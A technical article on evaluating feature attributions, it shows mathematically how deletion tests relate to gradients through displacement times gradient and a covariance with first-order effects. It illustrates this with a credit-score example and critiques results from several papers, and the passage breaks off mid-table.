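# Why faithful attributions should correlate with a model's gradient: the first-order analysis of deletion

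## Attribution scores, gradients and deletion tests

A feature attribution scores each input, or feature, of a machine-learning model by how much it mattered to one of the model's outputs. Features can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the entries on a loan application. Researchers have devised dozens of attribution methods, and two methods often give quite different scores for the same prediction, so researchers also need ways to check the scores. In a common check, the deletion test, a tester removes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the model's output falls.

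Many attribution methods start from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each feature at a single input. Deletion tests make large changes to the input and don't use derivatives. But when the model is smooth and the deletions are small, the two are related through a covariance between the attribution scores and effects computed from the gradient.

A model f takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) with n features and returns a single number f(x), the model output. An attribution is a vector a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ represents the influence of feature i on f(x). *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same symbols. If a model returns many numbers, as an image classifier with a thousand categories does, the tester picks one, usually the score or probability of the predicted category.

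### A credit score with four features

American lenders already have to supply a rough attribution. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, as the Federal Register (2011) sets out, a lender that used a credit score in turning someone down must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five in some cases). Take an invented scoring formula, far simpler than a real one, with income in thousands of dollars:

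f(x) = 500 + income + 10 × (years of credit history) − (% of credit limit in use) − 20 × (missed payments)

An applicant earns $60,000, has 12 years of credit history, uses 20% of her limit and has missed one payment. Her score is 640. The average applicant scores 580.

| Feature | Input x | Replacement value b | Displacement d | Gradient g | Drop if deleted alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($1,000s) | 60 | 40 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
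| Years of credit history | 12 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| % of credit limit in use | 20 | 30 | −10 | −1 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −20 | −10 |

The formula needs four numbers, so a tester cannot leave one out. Deletion, which many papers call "masking", means swapping the feature's value for an uninformative replacement value b, often called the baseline. Here b is the average applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: all zeros, the population mean, a draw from the training data, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred copy of an image. The choice can reverse a result. Replacing this applicant's 20% credit use with the average of 30% lowers her score by 10 points. Replacing it with zero raises her score by 20, because the formula gives higher scores to people who use no credit.

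The displacement d = x − b is the difference between each feature's original value and the value that replaces it in deletion. The drop is the output before deletion minus the output after it, so it is negative when the output rises. That happens here when the tester replaces one missed payment with the average, which is half a missed payment.

The gradient g is the vector of partial derivatives of f at x, so each entry gives the rate at which the output rises as one feature increases and the others stay fixed. In a weighted sum like this one, the entries are the weights and are the same for every applicant, whereas in a neural network they change from input to input. A feature with a large entry doesn't necessarily cause a large drop when deleted. Missed payments has the largest entry in the table by absolute value, but the applicant is only half a payment away from the average, so deleting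 that feature moves her score by 10 points, while deleting credit history moves it by 40. For a weighted sum, displacement times gradient gives the drop exactly.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose two attribution methods explain the applicant's score of 640. Method A gives 35 to credit history, 30 to income, 5 to credit use and −10 to missed payments. Method B gives 25 to missed payments, 20 to income, 10 to credit use and 5 to credit history. B is wrong about this formula and this applicant, because her long credit history raised her score the most and her missed payment lowered it. A loan officer might well prefer B anyway, since lenders care about missed payments.

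In the standard terms, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Tests of attributions work with something narrower than the reasoning process, the model's behavior on the input, because that is what a tester can observe.

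From this they draw a strict rule that human opinion of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because people who could recognise the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that might recognise a car partly from the road beneath it. An attribution that highlights the road is then right about the model, but it scores lower when compared with a box that a person drew around the car. More recently, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared several ways of training a model with guidance on its explanations, and found that gains in plausibility did not reliably bring gains in fidelity. One method could make a model more robust to changes in shortcuts (cues that happen to accompany the right answer) and still lower the measured fidelity of its explanations.

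Anyone can see from the credit formula that A beats B, but nobody can read a network with millions of weights that way. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call it a paradox that judging an explanation takes precise knowledge of the model's behaviour, when people want explanations because they lack that knowledge. Testers therefore use indirect measures, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that two proxies can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Deletion is one of the most popular proxies, and Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, still describe it and its mirror image, insertion, as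 a frequent way of assessing faithfulness.

### Running a deletion test

The procedure is mechanical:

1. Compute the attribution for one input and rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Set the top feature to its replacement value, run the model again and record the output.
3. Leave that feature deleted, delete the next one down, and record the output again. Carry on to the end of the ranking or to some chosen fraction of it.
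4. Do the same with the features in random order, many times over, and average the results.

For the credit applicant this gives the following outputs.

| Features deleted | Order of method A | Order of method B | Random order (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 1 | 600 | 650 | 625 |
| 2 | 580 | 630 | 610 |
| 3 | 570 | 620 | 595 |
| 4 | 580 | 580 | 580 |

A method's deletion curve plots the model's output against the number of deleted features. Every curve starts at the original score and ends at the average applicant's score, whatever the attribution, so we can distinguish a good ranking from a bad one only by the path in between. Method A's curve falls steeply, then rises at the last step, when the tester deletes the one feature that had been lowering the score. Method B's curve rises at first.

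The random order serves as a control, because deleting almost any feature tends to lower the output of a model that was confident to begin with. After two random deletions, the applicant's score has fallen by 30 points on average. The useful measure is therefore the excess drop, which is the drop minus the average drop from deleting the same number of features at random. After two deletions, method A has an excess drop of 60 − 30 = 30 points, and method B has one of 10 − 30 = −20, which is worse than chance. The control also removes some, but not all, of the effect of feeding the model strange inputs. Cai and colleagues describe the standing worry that an output may fall because the altered input no longer resembles the training data, rather than because it has lost anything important.

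Researchers also use the same control on data other than images. *TabSHAP* (2026) deletes entries from income and heart-disease records and tracks the probability of the category the model first predicted, with a random permutation of the entries for comparison. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) drew 30 sales series at random from a panel of 174,685, measured the gap between the attribution-ordered and random-ordered curves for each series, and tested whether the average gap differed from zero. Neither a rise nor a fall in a sales forecast is favoured, so the study measured the size of the change in either direction, and its deletion curve should rise.

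Testers usually compare methods by reducing each curve to one number. Petsiuk and colleagues use the area under the curve, where lower is better. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) use the average drop over all steps, including the starting point, where the drop is zero. Higher is better. By this measure, method A scores 46, the random order 30 and method B 16. Both measures depend only on the order of the features. For example, giving credit history a score of 3,500 would not have changed method A's curve.

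### Where the gradient and the deletion test came from

Explaining a single prediction by its gradient predates the current generation of neural networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the predicted probability at the input. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature a little would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly. They tested the method on flowers, handwritten digits and molecules. On the molecules, it picked out chemical groups that experts already associated with toxicity.

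*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) brought the method to deep image classifiers and gave what is now the usual justification for it. If the score for a category were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but a first-order Taylor expansion (the straight-line approximation to a function near a point) approximates it as one near any given image. The weights in that approximation are the gradient, which can be computed in one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient, kept the largest value across each pixel's colour channels, and called the result a saliency map. They then used these maps to locate objects in photographs. In a public competition, their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the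 winner, whose system was trained on object positions. That is a respectable result for a method that was not trained to locate objects. However, the error rate measures agreement with boxes around objects, so it bears more on plausibility than on faithfulness.

The deletion test grew out of a separate line of work that sought to check heatmaps against the model itself. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that passes a network's output backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels without using gradients. To test it, Bach and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from −1 to 1, and flipped the sign of the highest-scoring pixels first. The score for the correct digit fell much faster than when they flipped pixels with scores near zero. Flipping the top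 pixels of a 3, many of them blank background, tended to turn it into an 8.

Samek and colleagues extended pixel flipping to colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most relevant square first, until they had altered 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They tested 5,040 images from each of three collections and used random orderings as the control. Petsiuk and colleagues later named the test deletion and paired it with insertion, which starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. For deletion they set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion begins at the original image and so tests the model near it, whereas insertion begins far away. The gradient also describes the model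 at the original image.

In the first large comparison, however, Samek and colleagues found that ordering squares by the size of the gradient did worse than ordering them at random on one of the three collections, the scene photographs of SUN397. On another, MIT Places, with the same classifier, it did clearly better than random, at least over the first deletions. They put the difference down to the classifier not having been trained on SUN397 photographs. They also objected in principle that a partial derivative gives the change that would make an image more or less like a car, rather than showing which parts of the image are evidence for a car now.

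### Covariance over the features of one input

Covariance measures whether two lists of numbers go up and down together. For two scores u and v on the same n features,

Cov(u, v) = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄)

where ū and v̄ are the averages of the two lists. A feature that lies above average on both lists, or below average on both, adds a positive term; one that lies above on one list and below on the other adds a negative term. Correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of both lists, which removes the units and leaves a number between −1 and 1.

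Method A's scores have a covariance of 312.5 and a correlation of 0.94 with the drops in the last column of the first table. For method B, the covariance is −112.5 and the correlation is −0.79.

These sums run over the four features of one applicant, so each applicant has her own covariance. A correlation in statistics usually runs over a dataset instead, as when an analyst asks whether people with higher incomes miss fewer payments. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) uses correlation within a single input as a test of faithfulness. It compares relevance scores with the drops in probability from removing features, and only then pools the results over many inputs.

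Wang, Cheng and Suo (2025) relate attributions to the gradient instead of to measured drops. In *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series*, they argue that a faithful explanation "must be positively correlated with the model's local sensitivity", meaning the gradient, and they derive this from how the output changes when the top-scored features are deleted. This is surprising because a deletion test doesn't involve computing a derivative. The test works just as well on a decision tree, whose output moves in jumps and whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so no attribution could correlate with it. Why should success in a deletion test require agreement with the gradient?

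## What deleting inputs does to the output, to first order

Deleting a feature moves the input from one point to another. To first order, the output changes by the feature's displacement times its gradient at the starting point. Ranking features by gradient alone can therefore put them in the wrong order, because some features move further than others.

### The first-order expansion

Suppose a tester deletes a set S of features. The altered input, x_S, has the replacement value bᵢ for every feature in S and the original value xᵢ for all the others, so each feature in S changes by bᵢ − xᵢ = −dᵢ.

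Now imagine the tester making this change gradually, sliding all the features in S from their original values to their replacement values at a steady pace. At the start of the slide, each feature lowers the output at a rate of dᵢgᵢ, its speed times the output's sensitivity to it. If these rates stayed the same until the end, the total fall would be the sum of the dᵢgᵢ. In most models the rates change along the way, so the full formula has a second term, the remainder R(S):

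f(x) − f(x_S) = Σ_{i∈S} cᵢ + R(S), where cᵢ = dᵢgᵢ

The left side is the drop, and cᵢ is the first-order effect of deleting feature i. First-order effects add up, so the predicted drop for any set of deleted features is the sum of their cᵢ. A model with n features has 2ⁿ possible sets to delete, far too many to test individually for a photograph, but one gradient and n multiplications give all the cᵢ needed to predict the drop for any of them.

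The remainder is zero for a weighted sum, such as the credit formula, but it can be nonzero for a product of two features. For f = x₁x₂ at x = (3, 2), with zero as the replacement value, the gradient is (2, 3) and both first-order effects are 6. Deleting either feature alone takes the output from 6 to 0, as predicted. Deleting both also lowers it by 6, but the predicted drop is 12, so the remainder is −6. If the tester moves both features only a tenth of the way to zero, the predicted drop is 1.2 and the actual drop is 1.14. Making the move ten times shorter therefore shrinks the remainder by a factor of 100, to −0.06.

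In a real network, the size of the remainder depends on how quickly the gradient changes along the path from the original input to the input with deletions. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) lists several reasons why a map of local gradients can do worse when the deletions are large: saturation (the output has flattened near the input), other nonlinear effects, interactions between features, and artifacts of the masking.

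The first-order effect is itself an attribution method. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, treat attribution as dividing a change in output among the features. This is easy at first order because each term in the sum involves only one feature. They measure the difference from the input to the baseline, so their scores are −cᵢ, the predicted change in output rather than the predicted drop. When the replacement value is zero, the displacement is the input itself and cᵢ becomes gradient × input, a popular method that multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value.

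*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the exact drop in output from deleting a single feature equals the feature's value times the average slope of the output as that feature alone is reduced to zero. The first-order effect uses the slope at the original input instead of this average.

### Displacement times gradient, not the bare gradient

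Consider f = 2x₁ + x₂ at x = (−1, 1), again with zero as the replacement value. The gradient is (2, 1), so ranking features by the gradient puts x₁ first. Deleting x₁ moves it from −1 to 0 and raises the output by 2. The displacement is (−1, 1), so the first-order effects are −2 and 1, and the right feature to delete first is x₂.

| Ranked by | First deletion | Output at start | After one deletion | After both |
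|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x₁ | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Displacement × gradient | x₂ | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The same happens with any feature that has a positive gradient and lies below its replacement value.

Both the sign and the size of the gradient can be misleading. In a photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1 and black as the replacement value, a pixel that is already black can have a very large gradient, but deleting it changes nothing. The gradient also depends on the units of the input. In the credit formula, the bare gradient happens to rank the applicant's inputs correctly, with credit history first and income second. If the lender recorded credit history in months, its weight would fall from 10 to 0.83 and its displacement would rise from 4 to 48. The first-order effect would still be 40 points, but the gradient would now rank income first.

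The gradient alone is guaranteed to rank features by their first-order effects only when deletion lowers every feature by the same amount. The effects are then the gradient times a positive constant, so the two rankings agree. If two features have different displacements, some gradient will rank them in the wrong order. For example, with displacements of 2 and 1 and gradients of 10 and 11, the second feature has the larger gradient, but deleting the first lowers the output by 20, compared with 11 for the second. If deletion *raises* every feature by the same amount, the gradient's ranking is exactly reversed.

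The gradient can still be the right score for a different question. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The person has $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The next dollar should go into the second, because its gradient is nearly ten times larger. But the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted total and the second for only $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution to the total a global one, which is the kind a deletion test measures. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) adopts the distinction and recommends comparing scores only with others of the same kind.

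### Why the gradient is the only accurate rate

The gradient does have a special status among local scores. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, ask what it would take for scores to be quantitatively faithful, in the sense that step times score predicts the change in output. For a differentiable classifier C, a vector of scores s and a step h, they write

C(x + h) = C(x) + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + e(h)

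where e(h) is the error of the prediction. It isn't enough to ask that the error vanish as the step shrinks. Any scores at all would pass, since a tiny step barely changes the output and the predicted change is tiny as well. They therefore require the error to vanish faster than the step, so that e(h) divided by the length of h goes to zero. Their theorem is that the gradient meets this requirement and nothing else does.

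A function of one variable shows the difference. The gradient of x² at x = 3 is 6. Compare it with a rival score of 5:

| Step | Actual change | Error with score 6 | Error with score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.0601 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

Both errors shrink, but the gradient's error falls from 10% to 1% of the step, while the rival's stays at about 100%.

The proof works the same way. The gradient qualifies by the definition of a derivative. To see that nothing else does, suppose some other scores s also qualify. For a step of size t in feature i alone, the predicted change is t·gᵢ using the gradient and t·sᵢ using s. Both predictions approximate the same actual change, so the gap between them, t·|gᵢ − sᵢ|, is at most the sum of their errors. When we divide both sides by t, the right-hand side goes to zero as the step shrinks, but the left-hand side, |gᵢ −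 sᵢ|, doesn't depend on t, so it must be zero.

Potyka and colleagues add a second proposition, that the gradient's error becomes negligible next to that of any other set of scores. This holds along any direction in which the gradient and the other scores predict different changes, a restriction they don't state. For a step h, gradient g and other scores s, the two errors differ by Σᵢ hᵢ(gᵢ − sᵢ), so if the scores differ from the gradient on only one feature, the errors are identical for steps that leave that feature unchanged.

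Yeh and colleagues also arrive at the gradient, but by minimizing infidelity, the average squared gap between the step times the score and the actual drop in the output. When each step changes one feature, the best score, meaning the one that minimizes infidelity, approaches the gradient as the step shrinks to zero. If each step instead sets a feature to zero, the best score times the feature's value equals the drop from deleting that feature. So as steps grow toward full deletions, the best score moves away from the gradient, unless the model is linear.

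These results concern scores that will be multiplied by a step. Many attribution methods instead produce scores that are meant to add up to the whole difference f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) combines completeness with two other common requirements: a feature that never affects the output scores zero, and the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. For a linear model, these three requirements fully determine the scores. The model is a sum of pieces that each use one feature. Within a piece, every other feature scores zero, so the feature it uses must receive the whole difference, which is its weight times its displacement. Adding the pieces back together gives dᵢgᵢ for every feature. For a smooth nonlinear model, any method that meets the three requirements gives displacement times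 gradient plus a correction that comes from the model's curvature. There is therefore a good case for using the gradient as a rate and a separate one, easily confused with it, for using displacement times gradient as a share of the drop.

### SHAP and the weights of a logistic regression

Potyka and colleagues, for example, trained logistic regressions, which pass a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to give a probability, on three medical and banking datasets. They treated the weights as the true effects and measured how well four attribution methods ranked the features. The table gives Spearman correlations (correlations between rankings), averaged over the test inputs.

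| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | SILO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (8 features) | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | −0.073 |
| Breast cancer (30 features) | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.378 | 0.272 |

LIME and SILO fit a simple linear model around the input and report its coefficients. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It scores each feature by how much learning its value changes the expected prediction, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Potyka and colleagues conclude that SHAP doesn't seem to capture the classifier's behavior at all, and they recommend the gradient for differentiable models of continuous data.

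The perfect score in the gradient column was guaranteed, as Potyka and colleagues point out. The gradient of a logistic regression is its weights times one positive number, the slope of the sigmoid at that input, so ranking features by gradient must give the same order as ranking them by weight.

SHAP's low scores also have a simple explanation. On a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. This is displacement times gradient, with the mean as the replacement value. The formula appears in the paper that introduced SHAP, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it. In such a model, learning the value of feature i changes the expected prediction by the same amount whichever other features are already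 known, so the average over all orders is that amount. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) calls the weight a feature's importance and the Shapley value its influence.

A feature with a large weight can therefore have a SHAP score of zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a person of exactly average height and weight, for whom both features score zero when the mean is the baseline. Something similar probably happened with the first diabetes patient in the test data of Potyka and colleagues. Body mass index has the second-largest weight in their model, 2.855, but its SHAP score for this patient is −0.006, as one would expect if the patient's index were slightly below average.

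Correct SHAP scores on a linear model should show no overall agreement with the weights. Each feature's displacement from its mean averages to zero over the dataset, so its SHAP score does too, however large its weight. The covariance between SHAP scores and weights, taken over the features of each input and then averaged over the dataset, is therefore exactly zero. Rank correlations, an S-curve and correlated features make this result slightly inexact, but a perfect implementation of SHAP would still produce about what the experiment found, small numbers of either sign. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a working SHAP implementation from a broken one. A fairer test would compare SHAP scores with weight times displacement.

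The complaint is still partly right. A patient who sees a slightly negative score for body mass index might conclude that gaining weight would lower the predicted risk, when it would raise it. The gradient is a better guide than the score for advice on what to change.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) reports the same split for a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, returned the weights. SHAP, gradient × input, LIME and two other methods returned the weights times the input. In the other study, LIME had matched the weights alone. The likely reason for the difference is that Han and colleagues used a version of LIME that switches features on and off, whereas the other version shifts them by small amounts.

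### How the best attribution depends on the replacement value

Since the first-order effect depends on the displacement, changing the replacement value changes which features a faithful attribution should rank highest. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) studies this for linear models, where the mathematics is exact, and then for image classifiers.

They score a deletion curve by its area, which they compute by adding up the outputs after each of the n deletions. In a linear model, the feature that the tester deletes first stays deleted for all n steps and lowers every one of those outputs, the second lowers n − 1 of them, and so on. With c₍₁₎ for the first-order effect of the feature deleted first, the total is

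n·f(x) − [n·c₍₁₎ + (n − 1)·c₍₂₎ + … + 1·c₍ₙ₎]

The total is smallest when the bracket is largest. By the rearrangement inequality, a sum of products like this is largest when the biggest multipliers go with the biggest numbers, so the best order runs from the highest first-order effect to the lowest. For the credit applicant, the bracket is 4·40 + 3·20 + 2·10 − 10 = 230, and 4·640 − 230 = 2,330, which matches the sum of the four outputs on method A's curve.

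With zero as the replacement value, the first-order effect of deleting a feature is xᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's weight, so gradient × input gives the best possible curve. Picard and colleagues show that three other methods rank features in the same order on a linear model. Occlusion, which measures the drop from deleting each feature alone, gives xᵢwᵢ. RISE, which averages the output over many random masks that keep the feature, gives half of xᵢwᵢ plus a constant shared by all features. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the displacement, gives xᵢwᵢ. The paper has a stray factor of ½ here, which doesn't affect the ranking. With the mean as the replacement value, the best score would be (xᵢ − mean)·wᵢ.

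In their second proposition, the tester adds a random number to a feature, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, instead of replacing the feature. Picard and colleagues state that the best attributions are then saliency, meaning the signed gradient, and SmoothGrad, which is identical on a linear model. The gradient does replace gradient × input here, because the noise moves every feature by the same amount on average, but the sign appears to be wrong. The noise raises each feature by ½ on average, so the average displacement is −½ and the average first-order effect is −½wᵢ. Perturbing a feature with a positive weight therefore raises the output, and the best order starts with the lowest weight, the reverse of the order in the proposition.

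The earlier example confirms this. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at (−1, 1), the output starts at −1. Noise in x₁ raises it by 1 on average, and noise in x₂ raises it by ½. The gradient's order perturbs x₁ first, so the average outputs after the two steps are 0 and ½, which total ½. The opposite order scores better because its averages, −½ and ½, total only 0.

The error seems to come from misapplying the rearrangement inequality. In both proofs, Picard and colleagues need to minimize a sum whose multipliers shrink from the first feature to the last. They conclude that the features should run from highest to lowest, but that order maximizes the sum. The proof for zero replacement also loses a minus sign, which cancels this mistake and makes the result correct. Nothing cancels it in the noise proof. Their corollary that the same methods are best for insertion has the same problem in the noise case. The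 proposition would be right for noise between −1 and 0, which lowers features on average. For noise centered on zero, every order would have the same average curve.

It is still true that no attribution is best for every way of deleting features, even on a linear model. A noise test can also still favor the gradient. Han and colleagues ran one on a neural network trained on the life-expectancy data, using 100 test inputs. When they set features to zero, gradient × input, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and occlusion did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did. Their test differs from the proposition because they measured the absolute change in the output, so increases and decreases counted the same. To first order, adding noise of standard deviation σ to a set of features changes the output by an average absolute amount of about 0.8σ times the square root of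 the sum of their squared gradients. The best features to pick are therefore those with the largest absolute gradients, regardless of their input values.

### Eleven replacement values on one network

To see how much the choice matters in practice, Picard and colleagues ran deletion tests on a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with over 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. They repeated the tests with 11 ways of deleting a pixel:

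- a fixed or random color: zero, a random color, the average or median color of the whole dataset, or the average color of the image
- random noise, either uniform between 0 and 1 or Gaussian
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area
- a version of the image with either the strengths or the phases of its spatial frequencies scrambled

The ranking of the methods changed a great deal from one replacement scheme to the next. The same happened on a vision transformer, a classifier with a different design, in a test with nine replacement schemes and 6,000 explanations. Rankings by insertion were steadier on the ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues attribute this to the strange, mostly blank images that account for most of the insertion score.

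The first-order formula suggests a milder reading of the unstable rankings than that of Picard and colleagues, who take them as a reason to doubt the deletion test itself. Replacing a pixel with black and replacing it with the average color produce different displacements, so they should have different best attributions. A test that ranked the methods identically for all 11 replacement values would be more suspicious. Picard and colleagues also ran each method at its default settings, so a method with its own baseline, such as integrated gradients, kept that baseline when the replacement value changed. Some of the instability may come from this mismatch, but the published rankings don't show how much, because on a deep network the remainder also changes with the replacement value.

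The experiments also use noise differently from the second proposition. They replace a pixel with noise, while the proposition adds noise to the pixel. For a linear model that makes a large difference, because the bare gradient would not be the best attribution when Gaussian or uniform noise replaces a feature. Gaussian noise centered on zero has the same average effect as replacing the feature with zero, so gradient × input would be the best attribution for both. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has the same average effect as a mid-gray pixel, so the best score becomes (xᵢ − ½)·wᵢ.

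Picard and colleagues then propose a replacement image made for each model. They adjust an image until the signals entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that it contains almost nothing the network can use to tell categories apart. Such an image removed information more efficiently than the standard choices while staying closer to the network's training data. It is still one possible replacement among many, and the displacement from it differs from pixel to pixel, so the bare gradient would still be the wrong ranking to expect.

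## How the first-order effect becomes a covariance

Suppose for now that the remainder is zero, as it is for a weighted sum, so the drop is exactly the sum of the deleted features' first-order effects. The excess drop in a deletion test is then n times the covariance, over the input's n features, between the first-order effects c and a second list of numbers. Depending on the test, this second list is either the attribution itself or a list determined only by how the attribution ranks the features.

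All the tests can use the same small example. Suppose a model has four features with first-order effects c = (3, 1, 1, −1). The average effect c̄ is 1, and deleting the fourth feature raises the output because its effect is negative. The attribution a = (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) has an average of 0.25. The attribution scores differ from their average by 0.25, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, and the effects differ from their average by 2, 0, 0 and −2. Multiplying the two lists of differences entry by entry and averaging the products gives Cov(a, c) = 0.8/4 = 0.2.

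### Deleting features at random, in proportion to their scores

The covariance with the scores appears most directly when the tester deletes features at random, with higher-scoring features more likely to be deleted. Suppose the scores aᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, and the tester deletes feature i with probability k·aᵢ, where k is small enough that no probability exceeds 1. The tester then deletes k features on average, and the expected drop is k·Σaᵢcᵢ.

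The random control deletes the same number of features without regard to their scores. Each deletion lowers the output by c̄ on average, so the control's expected drop is k·c̄. Subtracting it gives

expected excess drop = k·(Σaᵢcᵢ − c̄) = k·n·Cov(a, c)

The last step holds because a covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, (1/n)Σaᵢcᵢ − āc̄. The scores add up to 1, so ā is 1/n, and multiplying the covariance by n gives Σaᵢcᵢ − c̄. In the example with k = 1, the expected drop is 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.8, compared with 1 for the control. The excess of 0.8 matches 1 × 4 × 0.2.

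Subtracting the control turns the sum into a covariance, because the control supplies the product of the averages. Suppose the attribution is reversed to (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5), so that the highest score goes to the one feature whose deletion raises the output. The expected drop is still positive, at 0.2, because deleting all four features lowers the output by 4 and most deletions therefore lower it somewhat. The tester can see that this attribution does worse than chance only after subtracting the control's drop of 1, which leaves an excess of −0.8.

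Raw attribution scores are rarely probabilities, but a tester can shift and rescale them so that they are. Adding a constant to every score leaves the covariance unchanged, and dividing every score by a positive number divides the covariance by that number. Adding 10 to each of method A's scores for the credit applicant and dividing by 100 gives probabilities of 0.40 for income, 0.45 for credit history, 0.15 for credit use and 0 for missed payments. Deleting one feature chosen with these probabilities lowers her score by 27.5 points on average, compared with 15 for a feature chosen uniformly at random. Method B's scores only need dividing by their total of 60, and deleting a feature chosen with the resulting probabilities lowers her score by 7.5 points on average, half the drop from uniform choice.

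Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose a test for language models that is close to this procedure. They object that ordinary deletion treats all the deleted words alike, so two attributions that pick the same top two words get the same result even if they score those words very differently. The model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers, and their test, soft comprehensiveness, sets each number to zero with a probability equal to the token's score. To first order, the expected drop is Σaᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ is the sum of the first-order effects of the numbers that represent token i.

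The formula then divides by the drop from zeroing the whole text, which is n·c̄ when there is no remainder. The expected result is Cov(a, c)/c̄ + ā, ignoring a rule that counts negative drops as zero. In the running example this is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. The ā term appears because the formula has no random control. It is harmless if every attribution's scores add up to the same total. Otherwise, an attribution can do better by giving every token a higher score.

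Zhao and Aletras checked their test by counting how often it gave a real attribution a better score than a random one, across five attribution methods and four text datasets. This partly makes up for the missing control, since a random attribution whose scores add up to 1 has an expected drop of c̄. Soft comprehensiveness scored the real attribution better 52.9% of the time on average, compared with 39.4% for the version that deletes whole tokens. The improvement is clear, but the soft test is still a weak detector, since chance alone would give 50% if there were no ties.

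### Deleting the top k

An ordinary deletion test involves no chance. The tester deletes the k features with the highest scores, a set S, and the drop is the sum of their first-order effects. Let 1_S be the list with a 1 for every deleted feature and a 0 for every other. Its average is k/n, so the same algebra gives

top-k excess drop = Σ_{i∈S} cᵢ − k·c̄ = n·Cov(1_S, c)

In the example, deleting the top feature lowers the output by 3, while deleting a random feature lowers it by 1 on average, so the excess is 2. The formula gives the same excess, since the average of the product 1_S · c is 3/4, the product of the two averages is 1/4, and four times the difference is 2.

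The same reasoning covers sufficiency, a common companion to comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness is the drop in f from deleting the selected features, and sufficiency is the drop from deleting all the others. A good selection has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. When the first-order remainder is zero, the two add up to the total drop, f(x) − f(b), so they rank any two selections in the same order.

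*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* constructs a four-feature model in which they don't. Deleting all four features reduces the output from 20 to 0.

| Selected features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
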